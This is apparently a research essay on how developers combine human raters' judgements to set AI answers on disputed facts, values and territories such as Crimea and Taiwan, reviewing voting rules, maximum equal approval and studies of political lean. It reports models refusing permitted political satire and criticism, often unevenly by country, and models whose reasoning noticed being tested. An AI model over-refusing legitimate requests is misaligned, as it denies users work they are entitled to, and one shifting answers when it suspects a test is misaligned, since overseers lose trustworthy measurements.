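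Party loyalty causes a different problem, because loyal raters may give their party's answer whatever the evidence. Suppose 60 of 101 raters do this, while the other 41 judge independently and are right 60% of the time. If the loyal raters split 30 to 30, their votes cancel out and the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they split 36 to 24 in favour of the wrong answer, the majority is right only about 27% of the time. The result then depends more on how many members of each party the developer recruited than on anyone's judgement.

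Political balance may help explain why ordinary people did well in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021). Three professional fact-checkers researched each of 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking, while 1,128 Americans from Mechanical Turk saw only the headline and opening sentence. The average ratings of small, politically balanced crowds matched the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers matched each other. This is good evidence that a lay panel can screen news cheaply, but it doesn't show that the panel was right when the professionals were wrong. A developer can balance a panel between two parties only if it knows what they are and both are willing to take part.

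Balance is much harder to achieve across a border, where each side may get its news from its own government. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) compares state media coverage of Crimea, the Black Sea peninsula that Russia annexed from Ukraine in 2014. Russian state media reported 96–97% support for "reunification" in that year's referendum, with details of turnout and procedure. Ukrainian state media described the same event as an illegitimate annexation under Russian military pressure. If raters in each country rely on such coverage, the winning answer would depend mainly on how many raters came from each country, and adding a thousand more would provide little information about what happened.

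### When a vote has authority

If raters have authority, their majority doesn't have to be a reliable guide to anything. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines why a developer might accept this. Reasonable people disagree about values and nobody can prove whose are correct, so a developer can't justify imposing its own on users by showing that they are right. A democratic procedure offers a political justification instead, because the people affected had a say.

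This argument is attractive for a disputed political claim because one company's wording reaches people on every side, but it has several weaknesses. Steingrüber and Baum think the main worry about value imposition is coercion, but a model coerces users only if it restricts what they can do and they can't easily go elsewhere. They compare an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat with a supermarket that sells only vegan food, neither of which coerces anyone who can shop somewhere else. An answer about a border restricts people even less. It may still influence them, especially if they don't realise another model would have answered differently, but influence is a weaker basis than coercion for demanding a vote.

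Choosing the procedure is also difficult. In the five-region example, A's supporters would want a direct vote and B's supporters would want to count regions. They could vote on which rule to use, but that vote would need a rule too. Steingrüber and Baum call this a bootstrapping problem. They add that people who disagree deeply may endorse only principles too vague to guide a model. Something similar happened in Collective Constitutional AI, which dropped both statements about whether individual liberty or the common good should come first.

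The public may not want lay people to decide. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, an American study of who should judge online content, Republicans saw panels of experts as more legitimate than panels of lay people, and Democrats and independents favoured experts even more strongly. Respondents saw lay panels as more legitimate if they were larger, had relevant qualifications or could discuss the case first. These views are about moderating posts and may not carry over to training a model, but they are a reason not to assume that a popular vote will win public trust.

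Coyne also worries about responsibility. A developer that hands a decision to representatives has some reason not to interfere with it, and if the result does harm, it may be unclear who should answer for it. Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgement with public participation, with safeguards against a few uniformly aligned systems dominating the market.

A more basic objection is that a vote can legitimately decide what behaviour is allowed, as when a parliament sets a speed limit, but it can't make a statement true. If most raters prefer an answer that misstates what happened, the answer is still inaccurate, even though they had a right to be heard.

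The usual reply is that a developer must still choose what the model says. Declining to answer and reporting a dispute are also choices, and facts alone don't determine which response is best. Coyne gives the example of whether a model should take a position on who won the 2020 American presidential election or refuse to answer. Although there is a fact about who won, Coyne would let representative raters decide whether the model should take a position, because refusing raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

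The reply is right that somebody has to choose, but this only justifies letting raters choose between accurate answers. They could decide, for example, how much background to include or whether a model should volunteer an opinion on an open question. The argument is less convincing as a reason to let a majority withhold a well-established fact from someone who asks for it.

### Facts, status and values

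How much a vote can settle therefore depends on the kind of claim. Joe Biden won the 2020 US presidential election, and the certified results are much better evidence of that than any panel's opinion. Raters could still help judge whether an explanation of the results is clear. But a count of how many raters believe the results would largely measure party loyalty, and a model that merely reported a dispute about the winner would mislead its users.

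The status of Crimea involves several questions. Russia controls the peninsula, while most governments still recognise it as Ukrainian, and a developer can check both facts without asking raters. Whether the annexation was lawful is a question for experts in international law, and which state ought to govern Crimea is partly a question of values. Coyne recommends splitting raters' work into separate dimensions and collecting judgements on each in the way that suits it. For Crimea, that would mean using documents for control and recognition, experts for the law, and perhaps a representative panel for wording and emphasis.

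Some disagreements are almost entirely about values, such as whether religion should play a role in politics. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) put a version of this question to nine models in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*. Seven answered no and two answered yes, but five of the nine gave the opposite answer to at least one rewording. No official record can settle the question. Philosophers disagree about whether such questions have correct answers, and the jury theorem applies only if they do. Even then, the developer would need to know that raters are right more often than not, and it has no known correct answers to check them against.

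The case for letting raters decide is therefore strongest on questions of value. Representative raters could decide whether the model should give an opinion and which considerations it should always mention. If 60% of them want a role for religion in politics, the model can accurately report that most people in the sample hold this view. But the vote doesn't make it correct for the model to go further and tell users that religion ought to have such a role.

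A developer can apply this distinction by checking candidate answers for accuracy and then letting raters choose among those that pass. This check can affect the result more than the voting rule does. Suppose the evidence shows that A is true and its denial, B, is false. Once the developer removes B, A wins under every rule except the regional majority rule. Under that rule C wins, and the model reports a dispute about an established fact, unless the developer also rejects C as misleading. If A and B both leave out something important, as bare answers about Crimea do, only C passes and the raters have no choice to make. The people who check the answers have a great deal of power, so the developer should tell the public who they are.

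### Who gains in a territorial dispute

Suppose the claim in the five-region example is that a territory belongs to region 2. If the developer treats raters as representatives and allows all three answers, the voting or averaging rule determines which one users read. Pairwise majority selects A, the view of the overall majority. The regional majority rule selects B, the view of most regions. The pooled average selects C, which describes the dispute.

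Counting people equally favours populous countries. Regions 1 and 2 are no larger than the others, so A wins because they are unusually united, but real claimants can differ enormously in population. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) lists populations of about 146 million for Russia and 43 million for Ukraine, and 1,264 million for India and 188 million for Pakistan. If only residents of the two claimants voted, Russians would cast 77% of the votes on Crimea and Indians 87% of the votes on Kashmir. India would win if 58% of its people supported its claim, even if every Pakistani opposed it. In a vote on Taiwan, which has about 24 million people, residents of mainland China would cast about 98% of the votes.

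If each country has one vote, the votes of two rival claimants would usually cancel out, so countries with no claim of their own would decide. They might be more impartial, or they might vote with an ally or a trading partner. This rule would favour a claimant with many small supporters over one with a few very large ones.

The pooled average favours people who are content with an attributed account, which tells users who claims the territory and on what grounds, even if few of those people like it best. Attribution also replaces one contested statement with several that a developer can check, an advantage that none of the rules measures. For example, "Russia claims Crimea" is true regardless of who has the better case.

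An attributed account isn't neutral between the parties, though. A state that controls a territory often denies that there is any dispute, so reporting one gives the other claimant part of what it wants. South Korea, for example, denies that there is a dispute over the islands it calls Dokdo and Japan calls Takeshima. A poorly written account can also present a widely recognised claim and an isolated one as equals. Raters who settle for C because they fear the alternative may not check whether C mentions the difference in recognition.

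### When the regions already contain the answer

To count votes by region, a developer has to assign every rater to a region. If a rater lives in a disputed territory, the developer has to take a position on the dispute before anyone votes.

Standard reference data can also take a side in a territorial dispute. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a study that tests how many facts models know, drew its questions from Wikidata, a public database. Wikidata lists Loaita Cay under Vietnam, although China and the Philippines also claim it, and lists Cape Plaka in Crimea under Ukraine. The researchers decided either to drop such questions or to accept Wikidata's answer with a caveat. A developer that uses the same database to sort raters by country would count people in Crimea as Ukrainian raters. That matches the position of most governments, but it also takes Ukraine's side on the question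 the raters are voting on.

Assigning a disputed territory to one region or another can change the result. Suppose regions 2 and 3 both claim a territory that contains 40% of region 2's population, and everyone in the territory puts A first.

| Where the developer counts the territory's people | Regions for A against B | Regional result |
|---|---|---|
| In region 2 | 2 of 5 | B |
| In region 3 | 3 of 5 | A |
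| In a region of their own | 3 of 6 | A and B tie |

Counting the territory's residents in region 3 gives A a majority there of 74 to 66 for every 100 people who lived in region 3 before, and A keeps its majority in the rest of region 2. Oddly, assigning the territory to region 3 trains the model to answer that it belongs to region 2, while assigning it to region 2 trains the model to deny this. With different populations, the results could be reversed. In each case, the developer has taken a position on the territory in order to hold a vote about it.

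Treating the territory as a separate region gives its inhabitants a status that both claimants may reject, even though it looks fairer. If the developer instead counts everyone in a single pool and doesn't weight raters by region, regional borders don't affect the tally, but the developer still has to choose which population to count.

### Answers that already differ by language and country

Even without a regional vote, users already get different answers about territory depending on the language they use. Li and colleagues tested models that are now obsolete on 251 disputed territories, with questions in each claimant's language. GPT-4 assigned Crimea to Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian, but to Russia when asked in Russian, with a note about international recognition of Ukraine's claim. For territories with a known controller, it named the controlling state 76.9% of the time in that state's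 language and 63.2% of the time in the other claimants' languages. Telling it to answer as a UN peacekeeper narrowed the gap to about 7 points, while telling it to answer as a citizen of the claimant country widened it to about 20.

A year later, GPT-4o showed the same pattern in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024). It assigned the Spratly Islands to Vietnam in English, Malay, Tagalog and Vietnamese, and to China in Chinese. When the researchers supplied English documents with the question, its answers in Chinese switched to Vietnam, although most of the documents were neutral.

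Alali and colleagues studied disputes between countries with different languages, including those over Crimea, the Kuril Islands and the Aegean islands. In 36.7% of cases, a model's position reversed when the prompt changed from one side's language to the other's. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, favoured Greece in Greek and Turkey in Turkish. This figure probably overstates how often ordinary users would see a reversal. Many of the prompts asked which side was justified and listed only the two countries as options, so a model that would normally report the dispute had to pick a side.

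More recent models seem to favour the same side in every language, but to different degrees. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with twenty statements about the war in Ukraine, four of them about Crimea. Scores run from −100 (complete agreement with the Ukrainian side) to 100 (complete agreement with the Russian side). Averaged over the three models, the score was −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and below zero in all 112 languages tested. Scores were closer to the Russian side in the languages of countries where the public views Russia more favourably. Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda in the training text may be one cause, but the study didn't establish what caused the differences.

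The developer's country also matters. In Alali and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek's answers supported the Chinese government on Xinjiang, Tibet and the South China Sea, and continued to do so when the researchers supplied opposing arguments. In *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025), a Korean model's answers supported Korea's position in all four disputes tested, including the one over Dokdo, even when the questions were in other languages.

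Tests of this kind can assume an answer to the disputed question. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) scored 17 models on ten questions about Taiwan, asked in Chinese and English. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, passed a response only if it acknowledged the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China (Taiwan), so a careful report of the dispute could fail. The comparison between languages is still informative because Ko applied the same standard to both. DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese but only one in English. Ko reports that 15 of the 17 models showed language bias, but that count is too high because it includes at least two models that scored the same in both languages.

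Replacing raters with an AI judge could bring its own political leanings into training. In *Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), models scored the same policy proposals with only the supporting power changed. GPT-5 gave an average of 80.5 out of 100 when the supporter was the United States and 63.2 when it was Russia. A judge with this bias might mark down an accurate account of a dispute just because it attributes an argument to Russia.

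Some developers decide for themselves what general form an answer should take. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of models centred on Arabic, uses written instructions to generate training examples on sovereignty conflicts. The instructions require balance and support for peaceful, lawful solutions, but also fair representation of "the country's legal, historical, or strategic claims", with "country" in the singular. If a response can't follow the instructions safely and accurately, it must be a refusal. This method gives the public no vote and, in Coyne's terms, extends the developer's own judgement.

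## Seeking approval from each side, and how current models behave

Developers can instruct a model to be balanced, as with Jais 2, but someone still has to judge whether an answer is balanced. One option is to ask the people whose views it describes. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a rule called maximum equal approval. On a controversial topic, the developer asks people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their perspective. The developer then picks the answer with the highest approval rate among those that every side approves at the same rate. The rule is based on Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy.

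Stray rejects the simpler idea that AI should never change anyone's political views. A developer could train for that by rewarding a model whenever a conversation doesn't change how someone intends to vote. But good evidence sometimes changes people's minds, so this training would reward the model for hiding such evidence.

### How the rule picks an answer

Suppose 80% of raters support a policy, 20% oppose it, and the developer has two candidate answers:

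| Answer | Approval among supporters | Approval among opponents | Approval among all raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Slanted towards supporters | 95% | 40% | 84% |

An average over all raters favours the slanted answer, because most raters are supporters. Maximum equal approval picks the balanced answer, and would still do so if only 1% of raters were opponents.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define the rule in two steps:

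1. Discard any answer if another candidate gets higher approval from one side and at least equal approval from the other. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier.
2. Among these, pick the answer with the smallest gap between the two approval rates.

Without step 1, an answer that nobody approved would win, since 0% and 0% are equal.

If a developer could adjust an answer's wording as finely as it liked, the rule would normally pick the same answer as maximin, which maximises the lowest approval rate. With only a few candidates, the two can differ. Suppose one answer has 50% approval among supporters and 52% among opponents, while another has 90% and 51%. The first has the smaller gap, but maximin picks the second. Maximin seems better here, because choosing the first answer instead would lower supporters' approval by 40 points and raise opponents' by only one. In Stray and colleagues'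 data, the choice between these measures made little difference.

In the five-region example, the two sides could be the raters who put A first and those who put B first. C wins if everyone approves of their top two answers, as it does under group-aware consensus. If people approve only of their first choice, step 1 removes C, and A ties with B. The result therefore depends heavily on what the developer asks, because someone who would never choose a report of the dispute might still call it a fair account of their view.

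### A test on American policy questions

Stray and colleagues tested the rule on 20 contested American policy issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. They adapted 200 prompts from Reddit posts, some neutral and some highly charged. Five models gave their default answers. GPT 5.4 also wrote three more answers to each prompt, two arguing for opposite sides and a third giving each side a short paragraph.

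The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each stated their position on four issues and rated one answer per issue without knowing which model had written it. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree" with the statement "I approve of this AI response". The table shows the averages over all 20 issues.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
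|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT 5.4, a paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The two-paragraph answer won under maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. On average, people rated it only slightly lower than an answer that argued their own side, but the drop was much larger on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on moving police funding to social services.

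Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. This is encouraging, but 0.60 is closer to neutral than to "agree".

The pooled average would usually have picked the two-paragraph answer too. Based on the averages in the table, it would switch to the conservative answer only if conservatives made up more than about 78% of the pool, and to GPT's default answer only if liberals made up more than about 73%. So in this test, protecting each side separately would matter mainly when one side heavily outnumbered the other.

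### Approving an account and agreeing with it

People can approve of how an answer describes their view without agreeing with the whole answer. An opponent of abortion, for example, can accept that an answer states the case against abortion correctly and still reject the paragraph that follows. Stray's original question is only about fair inclusion, so it should allow more agreement across sides than asking which answer people prefer.

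The test suggests that people don't separate the two cleanly. Participants also rated whether each answer was fair, was biased and included their view, and all these ratings correlated strongly with approval. On average, people rated an answer that argued only their own side as fair as the balanced one or up to 2% fairer. One participant rejected the balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

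If a developer asked people to judge only the passage that describes their own view, an answer could endorse one of the views and still pass, as long as it described both accurately.

Distrust of AI can also make a slanted answer beat a balanced one, if one side is more distrustful than the other. Psychologists have found that people with strong views tend to see even-handed news coverage as biased against them. This does little harm if it lowers approval equally on both sides. But suppose opponents of a policy distrust AI and approve of every answer 20 percentage points less often than they otherwise would. A balanced answer that would have had 70% approval on each side now gets 70% from supporters and 50% from opponents. An answer slanted towards opponents, which would have had 60% from supporters and 80% from opponents, now gets 60% from each, so it wins. Stray and colleagues found almost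 no gap of this kind for their balanced answers, but distrust of AI could differ more between the sides in another country.

People could also withhold approval deliberately. In the example with 80% supporters, the slanted answer wins if enough supporters pretend to dislike the balanced one that their approval of it drops below 15%. Under maximin, their approval only needs to drop below 40%.

### Who counts as a side

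In the American test, the researchers defined the sides on each issue with one survey question, such as whether abortion should be legal. Party labels would have been a poor substitute because views on some issues, such as labour unions and the death penalty, were only weakly related to the general divide between liberals and conservatives.

Many disputes have more than two sides, and an answer can't describe every position. Stray and colleagues suggest finding the sides with a clustering method. If the developer wants k sides, the method guarantees representation to any sufficiently like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population. With five sides, the threshold is 20%, so the 15.2% of raters in the five regions who put C first might not get a side of their own unless the developer allowed at least seven. A group just above the threshold counts as much as a majority, even though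 a slightly smaller group may get no separate protection.

Adding a third side can also make the rule much harder to satisfy. Suppose one answer has approval rates of 70%, 70% and 20%, and another has 25% on all three sides. Equal approval and maximin both select the second answer, which three quarters of every side reject. A developer could avoid this by using a different measure of balance, such as the product of the approval rates, but would then give up equal approval.

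The clustering method includes any position that enough people hold, however implausible. Stray and colleagues defend this as a way of representing people instead of ideas. They also consider the objection that treating a powerful and a weak group alike preserves the powerful group's advantage. They reply that seeking equal approval from each side gives a small side more influence than its numbers would, and that the sides often disagree about which of them is powerful. This reply works fairly well for a territorial dispute between countries of very different sizes. For example, residents of Taiwan would together count as much as residents of mainland China.

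### When one side holds a false claim

Stray and colleagues tested only questions that depend on values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. They expect the rule to encourage accuracy anyway, because people will give lower ratings to misleading arguments from the other side, but they have not tested this.

The same reaction could remove a correction. Suppose one answer describes the arguments of people who deny that the climate is warming, then explains why the evidence refutes those arguments. 85% of people who accept the evidence approve of this answer, as do 30% of those who deny the warming. Another answer describes both views and stops there, and 55% of each side approve of it. Maximum equal approval picks the second answer, so it gives weight to a false claim if one side has a strong enough dislike of being contradicted.

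Stray and colleagues reply that most factual disputes are probably really about which sources to trust, which involves values. They also argue that a belief held by enough people to cause a recognisable controversy is no longer a fringe view, and that excluding its supporters could drive them away from a shared source of information. These are good reasons to describe the belief accurately, but they don't justify leaving out the correction. As with other rules, the developer could avoid this by checking the candidates for accuracy before the sides judge them.

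From 1949, the Fairness Doctrine required licensed American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. *AI's Political Architecture* describes the criticism that such neutrality risks false equivalence, and the widespread belief that many broadcasters responded by avoiding controversy. A model could also avoid controversy by refusing to answer. Maximum equal approval discourages this to some extent, because a refusal ranks below any answer that both sides approve of more.

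### What developers say they aim for

In public statements, the leading developers describe written principles more than counts of raters. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes objectivity as a default that users can override only with an explicit instruction. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages (the background instructions that accompany a conversation) to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

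OpenAI's employees write the Spec. Anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the result. The public contributes through feedback and consultations such as collective alignment. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency, so the details of its defaults may have changed.

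In November 2025, Anthropic called its approach "political even-handedness". Fortune (2025) reports that the company wants Claude to treat competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement. This standard applies to how the model treats each view, while maximum equal approval depends on how people react to the answer. An answer can give two views equal space and still please one side more, as the two-paragraph answers did on abortion.

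Written principles therefore set the stated target, and public consultation can influence their wording. Raters may still affect the trained model, since both companies have used human comparisons. But OpenAI describes no vote or average that decides a political answer, and it acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec.

Stray and colleagues criticise OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's own neutrality tests for measuring slant only between American liberals and conservatives, and for not asking people to rate the answers. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that complete political neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, so developers should look for good approximations. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) lists eight techniques for approximating neutrality, some for individual answers and others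 for whole systems or the wider range of AI products.

### Government rules on neutrality

In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). A later memo from the White House budget office (OMB), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to write the two principles into their purchasing policies and to let staff report answers that violate them. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office's director decides otherwise.

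According to Government Executive (2025), models must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own guidance on the principles in May.

Two further measures appear to still be in draft as of early December 2026. One is a standard contract clause from the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* reports that the revised version would require contractors to develop and monitor models in line with the principles. The public could comment until August 3. The privacy group EPIC and its partners object that the draft doesn't define "ideological neutrality" but lets the government test compliance with its own benchmarks. An administration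 could then pressure developers by threatening to end their contracts.

The other draft would reach beyond government purchasing. On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission published a proposed policy statement on accuracy in AI (Moriarty, 2026). The FTC argues that a company may be deceiving consumers if it distorts its system's answers to serve undisclosed ideological aims. Comments closed on July 31. The digital rights group EFF (2026) replied that developers can't complete a model's training without making value choices, so there is no purely factual version for them to distort.

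EFF's objection is strong for questions of value and weaker for plain errors of fact, which a regulator can check. The American principles also don't specify an aggregation rule. They could conflict with maximum equal approval, since a truth-seeking model should include a correction even if one side dislikes it.

### Recent measurements of political lean

Researchers now test political lean in several ways, and the results depend heavily on what they ask a model to do.

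For the Swedish election of September 2026, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) had six models write essays, speeches, social media posts and other texts in Swedish. Each model received every combination of 107 policy proposals, 77 writing tasks and three framings, which asked for a neutral, favourable or unfavourable text. Of the 148,302 responses, 146,350 were usable. An AI model labelled each one from "only pro" to "only con", or as a refusal. The planned human check of these labels is not yet complete.

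With neutrally framed prompts, ChatGPT's model wrote mostly balanced or ambivalent texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok 4.3 wrote mostly one-sided, supportive texts on 50, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so on 38. No model mostly opposed any proposal, but this may partly reflect the prompts' wording. The researchers' example of a neutral prompt is a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already invites support.

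Grok stood out from the other five models on migration, crime and gender. On a scale from −2 (opposition) to 2 (support), it scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, while the others averaged 0.83. On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, it scored 1.22 and the others averaged −0.03.

The Social Democrats, a centre-left party, were closest to all six models when the researchers compared average positions on 97 proposals, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The method also favours parties with milder positions. Each party scores −2, −1, 1 or 2 on each proposal, so a model that always scored zero would seem closest to the party with the fewest strong opinions. This matters most for ChatGPT, which was usually neutral.

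In March 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, tested how willing ten models were to criticise governments. Its prompts covered leaders and institutions in five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) analyses 13,524 responses. When asked for a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones.

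Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of requests about permissive places and 59% of those about restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%, while Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests. The laws alone don't explain the pattern, since Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, which protects political speech, but only 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places.

The models refused to give a yes-or-no opinion about a government 41% of the time for both groups of places, so a test that asked only for opinions would have missed the gap in refusals. All prompts were in English and came from an internet address in Australia, so the study doesn't show what people in the restrictive countries see.

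In October 2026, Anthony Ozerov of Vals AI, a company that tests models, published *How pro-China are Chinese models?* He asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of questions about China in several languages, covering facts, opinions and values. Answers that agreed with official Chinese positions or portrayed the government favourably counted as leaning towards China, and mixed answers scored zero.

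Companies in China must follow content rules on some political topics, but several Chinese models still criticised the government. GLM-5.3 Flash, for instance, answered yes when asked whether China violates human rights. Most of the recent Chinese models rarely refused to answer. Their lean appeared when they endorsed official positions, so counting refusals would miss most of it. DeepSeek's latest model, however, often refused.

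Most models gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, and the difference was much larger for Chinese models than for American ones. Telling a model that a company in the United States was using it generally reduced the lean. When models had to answer yes or no, the results sometimes changed substantially, and the models' reasoning more often mentioned what response might be expected in a test. In ordinary tasks, some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, also inserted official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China.

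### Why a lean doesn't identify the aggregation rule

None of these measurements shows how a developer combined its raters' judgements. Bruinsma and colleagues note that political patterns may come from training data, safety policies, system instructions or later training. The Oversight Board likewise says it can't determine what caused the refusals it found. Answers that vary by language could come from a deliberate default for each region or from differences between Chinese and English training texts.

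Even if raters' judgements alone determined a model's answer, different rules could produce the same one. In the five-region example, a model that affirms the claim might result from a majority vote by very large panels or from a pooled average of a skewed set of raters. A model that reports the dispute might result from the pooled average, from maximin or from a written instruction that no rater voted on.

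To isolate the effect of the rule, a researcher would have to train several copies of a model on the same judgements, changing only the rule, and give every copy the same political test. Few public datasets are suitable. Stray and colleagues point out that Community Alignment contains no political prompts, and that PRISM doesn't record participants' positions on the issues they discussed. Their dataset, PARETO, records positions and has about 19 people's ratings for each answer. Researchers could use it to compare rules, though only on American policy questions.
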